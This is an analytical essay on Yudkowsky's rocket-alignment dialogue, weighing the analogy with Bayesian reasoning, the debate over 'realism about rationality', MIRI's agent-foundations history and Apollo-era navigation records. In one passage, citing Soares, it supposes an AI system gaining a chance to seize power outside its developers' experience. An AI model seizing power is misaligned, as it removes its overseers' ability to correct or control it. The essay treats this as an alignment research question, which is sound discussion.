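A defender of the dialogue replied to the engineer that Yudkowsky was only trying to state where he thinks the understanding of AI alignment is and where it needs to be, and that he chose rockets because readers already understand them. Nothing in the dialogue, the defender wrote, is an argument that AI really is in the same state. The story describes one way the world could be, and readers then have to look for evidence about whether they live in that world. The defender had no objection to people who look and decide that AI is not missing anything like calculus. But he was alarmed that the engineer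 sided with Alfonso inside the story, where calculus *is* missing, because someone who would do that might not notice if something like it were missing in real life.

I think the defence is right about what Yudkowsky intended, and it answers the simplest form of the charge, because someone who only states a view cannot beg the question. But the dialogue is also persuasive writing. Beth calls the alignment problem the most urgent one, puts humanity's present chance of success at about zero, and has an answer to nearly everything Alfonso says. One participant in the same discussion read the whole piece as an attempt to convince people that AI alignment needs solving at all. A reader can easily think Beth has answered the objections to MIRI, even though her answers only address objections to rocket science.

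Her figure of about zero shows how this can happen. Seen from the Earth, the Moon covers about 1/200,000 of the whole sky, so even in a world without gravity, a rocket fired in a random direction would almost certainly miss. To apply the figure to AI, someone has to show that the outcomes people want are also a tiny share of the outcomes a powerful system might bring about. Yudkowsky has argued for that elsewhere, for example with the robot that floods the workshop, but in the dialogue he relies on the Moon being a small target in a large sky.

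### What the story should do to your beliefs

The defender's distinction between a possibility and evidence for it can be made exact with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after an observation. Let M be the hypothesis that AI research is missing a basic theory it needs, and E an observation. Then

P(M given E) = P(E given M) × P(M) / [P(E given M) × P(M) + P(E given not-M) × P(not-M)]

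The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose you give M a probability of 0.3, and the observation is that Yudkowsky has published the dialogue. He believes M, and the physics of rockets is the same whether or not M is true, so he would be about equally likely to write it in either case. If that likelihood is 0.9 both times, the new probability is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.63), which is 0.3 again. (That a well-informed person believes M may be some evidence for it, but you had that evidence before he added rockets.)

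Now suppose you learn something that has a probability of 0.9 if M is true and 0.5 if it is false. For example, you might learn that able people have worked on a basic question about AI for years and still cannot agree on what an answer would look like. The probability of M becomes 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.35), or about 0.44. A second, independent observation of the same strength would raise it to about 0.58. The dialogue cannot establish whether such observations exist, because that is a question about AI.

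The calculation works only if you had already thought of M. Many readers hadn't, and they can't apply Bayes' rule to a hypothesis they haven't considered. The story can introduce them to M, which is useful, but it doesn't help them judge how probable M is.

The reader who became less convinced may also have been reasoning correctly. As that reader pointed out, before you read something, the changes you expect it to make to your belief should average out to zero. Suppose you think MIRI's research has a 0.3 probability of being valuable. You trust the institute, so you see an 80% chance that its new explanation will contain a strong argument. If finding one would raise your probability to 0.35, finding none has to lower it to 0.1, since 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.3. Someone who expected an argument and found only an illustration, even a good one, therefore has a reason to think less of the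 programme.

### What an analogy can prove

The dialogue does prove something, though, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general rule. Alfonso assumes that research on cannonballs can't help with rockets, since nobody will fire a rocket out of a cannon. His reasoning depends on the rule that an unrealistic model can't teach you anything about the real thing. The cannonball on an airless Earth shows that this rule is false, whatever turns out to be true of AI. People who dismissed MIRI's work only because no real AI system waits for a proof before it acts relied on the same rule, and they needed a better reason.

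The bicycle is also a counterexample to a general rule, that nobody can do a thing reliably without a theory of it. So neither side can settle the question by citing a general rule, and we can't tell from the analogy alone whether AI is more like the rocket or the bicycle.

Philosophers have worked out what more an analogy needs before it supports a prediction. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), Mary Hesse compared gas molecules with billiard balls. Both move and collide, but molecules have no colour. She called the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of the remaining properties, which might or might not carry over and so suggest what to investigate next. To predict that one of them will carry over, you need a causal link in the familiar case between that property and the shared ones, and you must have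 found no essential difference that breaks the link. Paul Bartha, who wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article on analogy, has similar requirements. An arguer must state explicitly how the features are connected in the familiar case, and there must be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new one.

Gravity changes a rocket's speed and direction all the way to the Moon, so experience with level flight is a poor guide to aiming it. Small errors at launch grow into large ones, and fuel is limited, so the pilot can't correct everything later. Any vehicle under these conditions would be hard to aim by relying on experience with level flight.

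The analogy would become evidence if someone showed that AI systems have matching features: experience with weak systems is a poor guide to strong ones, small mistakes in a system's goals grow, and late corrections are difficult. The 2020 reviewer took the first feature to be the main point of the comparison and thought the parallel worked well. As a system takes on harder problems, familiar troubles such as too little data would matter less, and strange new ones would appear, such as decisions too clever for a human to follow. This hypothesis is clear, but the dialogue contains no AI systems, so support for it has to come from elsewhere.

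Rocket alignment may also differ from AI alignment in an essential way. A later critic of rocket comparisons pointed out that cannonballs and rockets obey the same laws, so measuring more cannonballs can never hurt. The comparison therefore makes it hard to see why anyone would do agent foundations instead of experiments on existing AI systems. The critic offered another story, set in 1666, about a man named Isaac who has a vague idea of "fluxions" and can explain it only through examples, such as coffee that cools faster when it is very hot. He fears that some fluxions are dangerous, but he won't study coffee because it may be a small and atypical part of the subject. The critic leaves open whether the danger is real. Isaac's idea may lead to differential equations or to nothing, or fluxions may exist without any general theory to cover them.

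I find this version fairer to the sceptics than Yudkowsky's, because Isaac may be wasting his time. It isn't perfectly neutral, since most readers know that Newton's fluxions became calculus. The critic also concludes that asking Isaac to base his theory more closely on coffee would be pointless in all of these worlds. But if there is no general theory to find, only the people studying coffee are doing useful work.

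The analogy can also serve as a source of questions, which is roughly what Hesse recommended for the neutral part of a comparison. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* uses it this way, granting that theory was necessary for reaching the Moon but listing other problems, many of them at least as difficult. Engineers needed suitable fuel, materials that could survive great heat, models of the stress on individual parts, and a way to find out what a rocket was doing in flight. Researchers can look for a counterpart to each problem in AI without assuming beforehand that one exists.

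### Beth's own arguments

Beth argues for her view in two places, and both arguments could apply to AI without relying on the reader's knowledge of physics.

The better one concerns the cannonball. Beth says that anyone who could really land a rocket softly on the Moon would be able to solve the cannonball problem easily, so "the fact that we can't solve it is alarming." Set out in steps:

1. Anyone who could land a rocket on the Moon could easily solve the cannonball problem.
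2. Nobody can solve the cannonball problem.
3. Therefore nobody can land a rocket on the Moon.

The argument is valid, meaning that if the first two lines are true, the third must be. In the AI version, directing a powerful system at a chosen goal replaces the landing, and tiling agents or logical uncertainty replaces the cannonball.

The first line is very plausible for someone who navigates by calculation. Anyone who can calculate a rocket's path under gravity can set the thrust to zero in the same equations and get the path of a cannonball. It is much less plausible for someone who has learned by practice. Doctors relied on aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Shepherds bred dogs to herd sheep long before anyone knew about genes, and they had no theory of dogs' goals. The sheepdog is a relevant example because the shepherd directs another mind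 towards a task, but it is limited because no sheepdog has ever been cleverer than the people who bred it.

Developers today get language models to follow most instructions without having solved the tiling problem, so the first line already looks false for those systems. But MIRI's claim was about much more powerful systems, and nobody can yet check it for those.

Even if the first line is only usually true, failing at the cannonball problem can be evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that you think there is a 50% chance that people can reach the Moon. If they can, there is a 95% chance that they would have solved the cannonball problem by now; if they can't, the chance is 30%. Their failure to solve it lowers the probability that they can reach the Moon from 50% to about 7%. But if practice often succeeds without theory, the 95% might be 60% instead, and the same failure lowers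 the probability only to about 36%. The size of the drop depends mostly on how closely the toy problem is tied to the real one, which Open Philanthropy's advisers and MIRI disagreed about.

Beth could make the first line safer by claiming only that anyone who could *work out in advance* that a particular course will end on the Moon could solve the cannonball problem. It would then follow only that nobody can plan a landing on paper, and Alfonso might still get there by trial and error. The weaker conclusion is still alarming if the first serious attempt has to succeed, but that is an extra premise, and the dialogue contains no argument for it.

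The argument also does not work in reverse. Solving the cannonball problem would remove one reason for thinking that nobody can land on the Moon, but it would not show that a landing is possible. Similarly, logical induction did not give developers a way to direct an AI system.

Beth also argues from a simplified case. Her institute's calculations leave out the air and other complications, and even then a rocket pointed at the Moon doesn't seem to get there. She adds that a more complicated real world is hardly going to make the trip easier. That reasoning is usually sensible, but a simplification can also remove the thing that makes a task possible, as leaving out the air would for an airplane's flight.

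Beth's conclusion about the rocket happens to be right, but it is harder to know whether the corresponding conclusion about AI is. The Löbian obstacle might result from the simplifying assumption that agents act only on proofs, and the only way to find out is to study agents that don't.

### What readers learned

Several readers said in a later round of reviews that the dialogue had changed how they saw MIRI. One had assumed that the institute worked on tiling agents and decision theory because it expected future AI systems to fail in those ways. When that began to look wrong, he no longer understood what MIRI was doing. The dialogue gave him another explanation, that MIRI had picked these problems to become less confused. Another reader said that the reasons for agent foundations had been unclear before the dialogue.

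These readers learned why MIRI chose its problems, and the dialogue is excellent evidence for that because MIRI is best placed to explain its own choices. But someone can understand MIRI's reasons perfectly and still think they are mistaken.

One reader was frightened by how far away a solution might be. Someone replied that the dialogue was mainly about the kind of difficulty involved, and that people in Beth's position couldn't tell whether solving a problem like the tiny vectors would take them four years or twenty.

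Other readers found it less useful. Some already knew MIRI's reasons from comments scattered around the internet. One grew tired after six or seven paragraphs, began skimming, and doubted that an argument between a humble, correct person and a smug, incorrect one would persuade anyone. The reader who had become less convinced of MIRI's agenda found an earlier post by Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the institute, far clearer and more persuasive.

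An admirer of the dialogue asked how well it worked on people who didn't already agree with MIRI. One participant in the reviews wanted to hear from readers who had not understood MIRI's work, or had understood it and remained unpersuaded. A few such readers responded, but all of them already spent time on a forum where MIRI's ideas were familiar, so their answers are a poor guide to how the story strikes an AI researcher who has never heard of MIRI.

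## Is there a theory of minds to find, as there was of motion?

The theory Beth's institute is looking for exists, because bodies in space obey a few short laws, and anyone who learns them can work out where a rocket will go. When Soares puts AI alignment at the "what is calculus?" stage, he assumes that reasoning and the pursuit of goals obey short laws too. If they don't, there is no comparable theory for AI researchers to find, though they may still be ignorant of many things.

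### Momentum and fitness

In September 2018, a month before MIRI published the dialogue, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo named this assumption "realism about rationality". A wiki page on the debate that followed, *Something like realism about rationality*, quotes his definition: "a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness".

Momentum is mass times velocity, and the total stays the same when bodies push on each other. A 70 kg skater who throws a 7 kg ball forwards at 10 m/s slides backwards at 1 m/s, and the same rule gives the speed a rocket gains by throwing out exhaust. An organism's fitness is roughly the number of offspring it can expect to leave. Biology makes little sense without the idea, but no biologist can calculate a moth's fitness by looking at it. Dark wings, for example, hide a moth on a sooty tree but expose it on a clean one.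 Ngo thought that a formula for fitness would have to describe the whole body, all the genes and the surroundings, which would explain why biologists don't have a simple one.

He grouped intelligence with fitness because all the known examples of intelligence, in humans, animals and neural networks, are messy. He granted that people cope with many situations evolution never prepared them for, which might point to a simple general principle. But animals can also thrive in new surroundings, and that doesn't make fitness any easier to formalize.

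The disagreement affects what you expect a very capable system to be like. A friend told Ngo that if someone made him far more intelligent, any contradiction in his preferences would break his thinking. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent might still be a patchwork, as people are, and that there may be no single correct way to make a person smarter. If he was right, the consistent agents in MIRI's papers are a poor model of future AI.

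One participant in the debate came to agree with Ngo because matrix multiplication, a standard operation on tables of numbers, shows that better algorithms need not be simpler. The schoolbook method needs about 1.07 billion multiplications for two tables of 1,024 rows and columns. Volker Strassen's method of 1969 needs about 282 million but is harder to explain, and the methods that are faster still in theory are far more complicated. Yet the definition of what all these methods calculate fits on one line. A theory of minds might likewise define good reasoning briefly, even if every system that reasons well is complicated inside. Logical induction is a definition of this kind. It would help researchers recognise good reasoning, but not understand the inner workings of the systems that do it.

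Fitness can also be treated more mathematically than Ngo's contrast suggests. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 1% more offspring. In the simplest model, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1% each generation, and the gene spreads from 1% of the population to 99% in about 920 generations. The mathematics is exact, but somebody has to measure the 1% first. Similarly, a theory of agents could let researchers calculate what a system would do from its goals and beliefs, but they would still have to find out its goals, which is where alignment researchers most need help.

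### What could anyone build on it?

Abram Demski, who was then at MIRI, disliked Ngo's framing. He agreed that rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but thought this made little difference to whether MIRI's research was worth doing. Fitness is part of the theory of evolution, which explains why animals resemble one another and what their parts are for. Demski compared MIRI to someone urging biologists to develop that theory, and its critics to people replying that biologists could do without it.

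He also denied that agent foundations was about perfectly rational agents. MIRI had inherited that ideal from older decision theory and was trying to adapt it to what a limited machine could do. Ngo doubted that perfect rationality was the right place to start. He argued that Einstein learned a great deal by imagining what happens near the speed of light, but that the idea of an organism with perfect fitness, which lives for ever and has endless offspring, hardly makes sense. He wasn't sure that thinking about such an organism would have led anyone to the theory of evolution. He expected people to learn more from intelligence that already exists.

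The wiki page distinguishes Ngo's objection from that of Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Ngo doubted that there was a mathematical theory of rational agents to discover. Shah doubted that such a theory would help anyone align an AI system, even if one existed.

Shah's reasoning starts from how people build complicated things, which is in layers. A programmer who writes "x + y" relies on getting the right sum and never thinks about the circuits underneath. This works only if each layer is extremely dependable. If every layer behaves as expected 99% of the time, and failures are independent, a stack of ten works about 90% of the time. At 80% per layer, it works about 11% of the time. Loose theories therefore support only conclusions that lie close to them, such as the warning that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. The wiki page sets out Shah's case as three premises:

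1. It is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
2. Real AI systems are at least two levels above the mathematics of rational agents.
3. That mathematics will always be imprecise.

Shah would rather study AI systems directly, just as someone who wants to know how antidepressants work would learn more from observing their effects on animals than from studying what makes animals evolutionarily fit.

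Demski answered that biologists have built on fitness, for example in the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. He also thought that safety needs a different kind of precision. A computer-security expert looks for an argument that the system is secure based on only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than trying to predict everything attackers will do. Shah replied that the assumptions still have to be about the system people actually build.

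That reply has held up well. The wiki page strengthens it by suggesting that even a precise theory may be hard to apply to AI systems built without it. Today's language models were built without such a theory.

The three positions lead to different expectations of abstract work. Ngo's view in 2018 implied that it would produce theorems about ideal agents with little bearing on real ones. Shah expected it to yield some interesting but rough ideas about AI, without much effect on how people build it. Demski hoped for an understanding that would let developers argue with confidence that a system was safe. Results so far look most like Shah's prediction, though Demski never promised quick results. He was pessimistic about finishing the theory in time to affect real systems, but worked on it because he was even more pessimistic about managing without it.

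### Isaac and the coffee

The critic who invented Isaac, the man who studies "fluxions" and ignores coffee, first tried a story closer to rockets. In it, an asteroid approaches England, and some scholars examine cannonballs and falling stones while Isaac wants a general theory of "Throwability". But Isaac still needs the scholars with the cannonballs, because mathematics alone can't determine which laws of motion our universe follows. Gravity could have weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, and the equations would still have been consistent. The Moon would then fall about 0.02 mm towards the Earth in a second instead of 1.4 mm, so someone has to observe the Moon to tell which law is true.

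Fluxions are meant to be different. Isaac suspects that the economy and people's beliefs are fluxions too, and studying coffee may teach him little about them. If he had more time, he wouldn't object to studying fluxions one by one as they turn up. But he thinks the danger is close, so he is looking for a general theory, even though he knows he will probably fail.

The story leaves open whether a general theory exists, but the critic is wrong that asking Isaac to pay more attention to coffee would be pointless either way. Even in the best case for Isaac, where fluxions turn out to be differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rate of change, he has noticed only that coffee cools faster when it is very hot. Suppose the coffee starts at 90 °C in a room at 20 °C and takes 20 minutes to cool to 55 °C. If it cools in proportion to its difference from the room's temperature, it will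 be at about 29 °C after an hour. If it cools in proportion to the square of that difference, it will be at 37.5 °C. Both rules fit what Isaac noticed, and his general theory covers both, so he needs to measure the coffee's temperature to choose between them.

In the story, Isaac's other example of a fluxion is that pendulums move faster at the edges of their arc. They are slowest there, though their acceleration is greatest. He could have discovered the mistake by watching a pendulum for a minute.

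Isaac has a point about danger, though. Coffee always settles to room temperature, so studying it would never prepare anyone for a quantity that grows without limit. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own size. It gets larger for ever but is finite at every moment. If it instead grows at a rate equal to the square of its size, its value after time t is 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1. A mathematician can discover this difference without having seen either case. MIRI hoped theory would give this kind of warning about behaviour that weak AI systems never show. But to know whether the warning applied to a real system, someone would still have to measure how that system grows.

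Altair (2025) defends an attitude like Isaac's in *Agent foundations*. He finds it "hard to even think of how experiments would be relevant" to what he does. He points out that powerful agents don't exist yet, so nobody can experiment on them. He also thinks that researchers already have plenty of information about agents but don't understand it. He compares the field to the theory of computation. You need some experience of life to think of a computing machine at all, but you can then work out much of what such machines can do without further experiments.

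One commenter objected that Altair can test his ideas on two sorts of agent, humans and current AI models, and questioned why a theory of agency that explains nothing about either would apply to the first powerful AI. The commenter also suspected that computation was a lucky case of a vague idea turning out to have a neat definition, and that people forget the many elegant pieces of mathematics that never proved useful.

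Another commenter replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and listed ideas that began as thought, such as Einstein's about simultaneity and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes would be an "aperiodic crystal", a structure that is regular without repeating. These are good examples of theory preceding evidence, but the objector fairly answered that such theories succeeded because scientists later tested them experimentally and discarded the ones that failed. Altair may not need experiments to find a theory of agents, but somebody will need them to test whether it is true of any agent that matters.

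### When AI was a science

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares argues that the search for a theory of minds used to be a normal part of AI research. Researchers were trying to understand cognition "back when AI didn't work very well". They failed, and their successors train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. Soares accepts the field's "bitter lesson", that general methods with more computing power keep beating methods built on human insight. He takes it to mean that the fastest way to make AI systems stronger will probably teach us little about how they solve problems, but not that there is nothing to learn.

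Several readers disputed the history. One said it was like complaining that "aerodynamics used to be a science until people started building planes." Another pointed out that the Wright brothers started with published aerodynamic data, found that much of it was wrong, and collected their own. Building gliders helped them improve the theory, which in turn helped them build better gliders. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the Wrights measured lift to understand it, while a developer can make a language model more capable without learning how it arrives at an answer.

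Soares credits the people who study the insides of existing models with laying "an important foundation stone" for a future science of artificial minds. He also predicts that they will find an incredible mess, full of coincidences and hacks. That prediction is in tension with the hope of finding short laws, and it is close to what Ngo said in 2018.

MIRI's sympathisers replied that a full account of how birds work would be enormously complicated, but people who build airplanes need very little of it, and an airplane can be simpler and more reliable than a bird. A theory of reasoning might similarly let people build clean systems in place of messy ones. The mess in today's models would then be irrelevant if developers were willing to build clean systems, but so far they have built messy ones because those work.

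Soares also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on any theory, including one that MIRI might have found. Newton's mechanics made very accurate predictions for two centuries, with only small anomalies such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. Its formula for a rocket's energy is wrong by only about one part in a billion at the 11.1 km/s needed to reach the Moon, but a probe at half the speed of light needs 24% more energy than the formula gives. Soares thinks an AI system with a real chance to seize power would be as far outside its developers' experience as that probe is outside Newton's. A theory of minds that had passed every laboratory test could still fail for such a system.

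### What came of MIRI's search

MIRI itself gave up the search as its main work in stages. It had concentrated on agent foundations from 2013, and according to its account of its strategy, it turned in 2017 to new research directions that involved much more engineering, which it pursued until 2020. In 2022 a colleague said that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed, and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to work on themselves. The colleague's explanation was that the research was producing results, but too slowly for the time they thought was left. Neither man had checked that explanation, but MIRI's official statements agree with it.

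After several years of looking at other options, MIRI announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and communications first. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) reported that he had lost his job when the institute eliminated its agent foundations team. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It still supported some of that research, but now considered extinction extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend work on the most advanced AI.

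None of these statements includes the conclusion that minds have no theory. They are about a deadline.

Others have continued this research. Altair's group, Dovetail, studies the nature of AI agents mathematically. An essay responding to Altair's, also called *Agent foundations*, welcomes its aim of understanding AI deeply, when much of the field follows whatever makes systems more capable. Demski kept working after he lost his post, and published the new theorems on tiling agents with two colleagues in 2025. The work on programs that cooperate by reading each other's code, which grew out of the same obstacle in logic, produced DupocBot in 2026. Both results build on work on problems that MIRI was studying more than ten years earlier.

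By August 2026 an organisation called Resolution, formerly Sequent, had also been hiring for agent foundations. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* praises it for taking seriously the idea that deep, principled theories of intelligence are waiting to be discovered. Ngo named and criticised realism about rationality in 2018, but he now holds something very close to that view and thinks that even sociology and ethics should be treated much more like physics. His reversal shows how far the evidence is from conclusive, since no experiment or theorem had settled the question in the intervening years.

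### How much does the failure prove?

Failing to find something is strong evidence that it doesn't exist only if the search would probably have found it. Say you think there is a 50% chance that a compact theory of minds exists, and that if it does, a small institute has a 10% chance of finding it in ten years. The institute's failure should then lower your 50% to about 47%. If you had given the institute a 60% chance, its failure should lower your 50% to about 29%. MIRI's team was small and the question is old, so 10% is closer to the right estimate than 60%. The wider field's failure in the decades Soares describes should count for more, because many more people were looking.

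Simple answers can also take a long time to find. Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* is the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, used to compute an artificial neuron's output. For decades most neural networks used a more complicated curve, the sigmoid, whose slope is never more than a quarter. When a network learns, each layer multiplies the correction signal by that slope, so ten layers of sigmoids can shrink it to about a millionth. The ReLU avoids this problem because its slope is 1 for any positive number. Kunihiko Fukushima had used the function as early as 1969, but the field took some forty years to adopt it widely. The example supports agent foundations less than it seems to, because researchers were finally persuaded by trying ReLUs and seeing that the networks worked better.

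One defender of realism about rationality pointed out that astronomers who insisted on a simple rule for the planets worked with circles for centuries, which was wrong, but their successors found the right rule. People who thought the heavens too complicated for any rule had no reason to keep looking. Ngo, who was still a sceptic then, replied that the planets are an example that favours realism, and that sociologists studying what makes people happy could work just as long on elegant equations while others learned more by running experiments.

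The failure is stronger evidence about how soon a theory might be found than about whether one exists. On the invented figures above, there is still a 47% chance that a theory exists, but only about a 5% chance that another ten years of similar work will find it. Someone could therefore agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that there is a theory of minds to find and that it was time to do something else.

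## Could trial and error alone have taken rockets to the Moon?

Even if there is a theory to find, perhaps nobody needs to set out to find it. The people who build the rockets might discover it as they work, because no rocket powerful enough to reach the Moon would fly without it.

Soon after Soares's essay appeared at the end of 2015, a critic argued that getting people to the Moon safely in Soares's imaginary world would take pretty much the same work as getting them there at all. Rockets had existed since at least the tenth century, but nobody flew one to the Moon, or even made one into a really effective weapon, before working out calculus, celestial mechanics and a great deal else. On this view, MIRI is like a group of tenth-century Chinese philosophers using their knowledge of fire arrows to do safety research for the Saturn V, the rocket that carried Apollo astronauts towards the Moon.

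A defender of MIRI agreed that this was a common criticism, but he thought the institute was more like Chinese mathematicians studying calculus and gravity. He considered that work hard, but much easier than making a Saturn V safe centuries in advance.

That reply answers the point about fire arrows but not the rest of the criticism. If building a rocket and aiming it require the same theory, a civilisation could not reach space and only then find that it cannot steer, as Soares imagines. AI developers would likewise have to understand alignment before they could build anything dangerous, and a separate institute would at best save them some time.

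The critic's history is slightly inaccurate. Archers shot the early fire arrows from bows, and true rockets probably appeared in the thirteenth century. In the 1780s and 1790s the army of Mysore, in southern India, used iron-cased rockets against the British, who fired their own version at Copenhagen in 1807. The makers of these early rockets relied on practical experience. Kazimierz Siemienowicz described rockets with several stages in 1650, decades before Newton published his laws. So rocket builders made some progress without the theory. But Newton's laws were 270 years old when the first satellite was launched, and nobody has built a spacecraft without knowing them. We therefore can't use history to run Soares's experiment, only to see which parts of the job depended on which knowledge.

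A rocket fired straight up can reach space and fall back, as a German V-2 did in June 1944. To stay up, it has to move sideways at nearly 8 km/s, which is the answer to Beth's cannonball problem. Anyone who put a spaceplane in orbit would therefore have already solved that problem, at least in practice. The engineer who sided with the spaceplane designers expected mathematicians to work out how to reach the Moon after that point.

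### Steering instead of aiming

Alfonso falls back on correcting the course along the way, which Beth expects to work only if the course is already good. A fin turns an airplane by pushing against air, but in space a ship can push only against its own exhaust, so every change of course uses fuel.

According to NASA's *The Apollo 11 Adventure* (1970), an internal account of the first landing, the burn that sent the crew to the Moon changed their speed by 3,182 m/s. The only course correction on the way out, a day later, was 6.4 m/s, or 0.2% of that. Apollo 8 was similar, with a departure burn of 3,040 m/s and corrections of 6.2 and 0.4 m/s, according to Orloff's *Project Apollo Statistical Tables* (2024).

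A small change in a spacecraft's speed near the Earth can greatly change how close it passes to the Moon. Soon after departure, Apollo 11's crew fired their engine for 3.4 seconds to get clear of the spent third stage. This planned burn added 6.0 m/s and reduced their predicted closest distance to the Moon from 1,300 km to 335 km, or by about 160 km for each metre per second. The exact figure depends on the direction of the burn, but at that rate a probe aimed at the middle of the Moon (radius 1,740 km) would miss it if the probe's speed were wrong by 11 m/s, or about 0.1%.

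Errors also need larger corrections the longer they last. Flight controllers skipped the first scheduled correction because waiting would raise the required change in velocity only from 5.2 to 6.5 m/s. Waiting another day, until the third slot, would have made the correction "prohibitive". The small error left after the correction would have taken 0.25 m/s to remove on the third day and 0.8 m/s some 17 hours later. The controllers left it alone because they could allow for it when the ship slowed down to enter lunar orbit. NASA's post-launch report attributes this to the accuracy of the one correction they did make.

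Beth is right about ships like Apollo 11, because large course corrections take too much fuel. With an exhaust speed of about 3.1 km/s, a correction of 6.4 m/s burns fuel equal to 0.2% of the ship's mass, while a correction of 1 km/s burns 28%. Apollo 11 also needed fuel to enter and leave lunar orbit.

She is right only because fuel is scarce, and Alfonso's method would work if it weren't. If we ignore gravity, a ship that accelerated as fast as a falling stone to the halfway point, then slowed at the same rate, would arrive in three and a half hours. The Moon would move only about 2° in that time, so the pilot could keep it in the window and steer towards it. But the trip would require a total change in speed of 123 km/s, and with Apollo's best engines, the ship would have to start with about 8 trillion tonnes for each tonne that arrived. This weakens Soares's comparison of his diamond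 problem to hitting the Moon if fuel and wind were no concern. Unlimited fuel and a strong enough engine would remove most of the aiming problem, but nobody has shown that unlimited computing power would do the same for AI alignment.

Pilots could steer by eye at the end of a Moon landing because calculation had brought them most of the way. NASA's mission report for Apollo 11 shows that the lunar module's computed position was off by about 6 km when the descent began. The causes included small pushes from thrusters, venting and undocking, and errors in the model of the Moon's gravity. Neil Armstrong saw that he was heading into a large crater, so he took over at a height of about 180 m and landed about 335 m beyond the point he had been heading for.

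### Fitting a curve

The same engineer also suggested that people wouldn't need a theory of gravitation, because they could quickly fit a curve relating the Moon's position in the sky to the direction of the rocket's thrust. He argued that approximate models are very often good enough.

Suppose a programme without Newton's laws has fired rockets straight up at 2, 4 and 6 km/s and seen them reach 211, 935 and 2,577 km. (These figures ignore air resistance and the Earth's rotation.) The engineers fit a quadratic in the square of the speed to these three points. It predicts the heights of flights at 3 and 5 km/s to within about 1%, so they have good reason to trust it. At 11.1 km/s it predicts a height of 16,000 km, but the rocket would climb to about 440,000 km, past the Moon. At 11.2 km/s the rocket would never come back, but a quadratic gives a finite height for every speed.

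A luckier engineer might plot one divided by the height against one divided by the square of the speed. The points lie on a straight line, which correctly predicts the flight at 11.1 km/s and also gives the speed at which a rocket escapes. The engineer would have found a consequence of the inverse-square law without knowing why it holds. Johannes Kepler similarly fitted ellipses to observations of Mars almost eighty years before Newton explained them. Kepler's rules, applied to rockets, would give you most of what you need to plot a Moon flight.

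The engineer is partly right. People can aim a rocket without an explanation of gravity, but their formula must have the right mathematical form, and an error in that form is hard to detect from low flights.

The engineers could also launch at the Moon itself and learn from each miss. If they had three settings to get right, each to one part in a hundred of the plausible range, blind guessing would take about a million launches. If they could tell after each launch which way to adjust, they could halve the range every time and would need only seven launches per setting, or 21 altogether, which a rich country might manage. But the settings affect one another, and the Moon's distance varies between about 357,000 and 407,000 km, so settings that work one week fail the next. The engineers would need to know how much of each miss came from the rocket and how much from the Moon's motion.

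NASA used a fitted correction where its theory fell short. The Moon has dense lumps beneath its surface that nobody could have predicted from Newton's laws, and Apollo 11 landed about 6 km beyond its target. On Apollo 12, controllers compared the expected radio tracking data with the actual data and sent the crew an adjustment during the descent. The lunar module landed about 160 m from Surveyor 3, a probe that had been there since 1967. In this case, the theory was already accurate enough that a small fitted number could correct the remaining error.

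### Heading for the rising Moon

One reader of the dialogue made the bolder claim that once you're in orbit, pointing at the Moon as it rises over the horizon does get you there, and that Apollo crews used this to judge their departure by eye.

A rough calculation doesn't support his claim. A ship in low orbit leaves by speeding up in its direction of travel, and it meets the Moon about 172° further round the Earth. The Moon moves 40° during a three-day trip, so it has to be 132° ahead of the ship at departure. From a height of 185 km, the Moon comes into view only when it is 104° ahead. At the right moment to leave, it is 28° below the horizon and won't rise for another seven minutes. A crew that waited to see it and then set off along their orbit would cross the Moon's path roughly 190,000 km from the Moon. A slower, five-day trip would reduce the miss to about 70,000 km.

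The rule works well in *Kerbal Space Program*, a computer game about building rockets, because the game's planet and moon are much smaller and closer together than the real Earth and Moon. On the real flights, a computer in the Saturn V steered the burn. According to the Apollo Flight Journal, Apollo 11's third stage re-ignited over Hawaii to send the crew toward the Moon, after a check of the ship's systems and star sightings.

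### The first 47 launches

Another participant in the discussion found the history encouraging. He said that people had hit the Moon on their second attempt and landed astronauts there on their first, which shows that they can solve difficult technical problems without extensive trial and error. He acknowledged that they had first used some trial and error on easier problems.

The second attempt he had in mind was presumably Luna 2, which struck the Moon in September 1959. It was really the sixth Soviet attempt to hit the Moon, and the eleventh launch towards it by either country. The Soviet Union did not announce its failed launches or give them numbers. Between August 1958 and the end of 1966, the two countries launched 47 rockets towards the Moon. (Other lists may differ slightly. This one leaves out two American test flights that were never supposed to leave the Earth's neighbourhood.)

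| What happened | Soviet | American | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rocket failed to send the probe as far as the Moon | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| The probe got that far but missed, or passed too far away | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| The probe reached the Moon but failed at its task | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| The probe did all or most of its task | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Most of the failures had nothing to do with aiming. The first American rocket blew up after 77 seconds because of a turbopump fault. The first two Soviet rockets shook apart because an added upper stage made the structure and the propellant flow vibrate in step. Engineers fixed this with dampers. Pioneer 1 climbed to 114,000 km and fell back because its second stage had stopped too soon.

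The engineers had the right law of gravity for all 47 launches, but some probes still missed the Moon. Luna 1 missed by about 6,000 km in January 1959, after a fault in the ground control system gave its upper stage the wrong burn time. Ranger 3 left too fast in 1962, and its course correction made things worse because someone had confused a plus with a minus. In 1965, Luna 6 started its engine for a course correction and could not turn it off, so it missed the Moon by 160,000 km.

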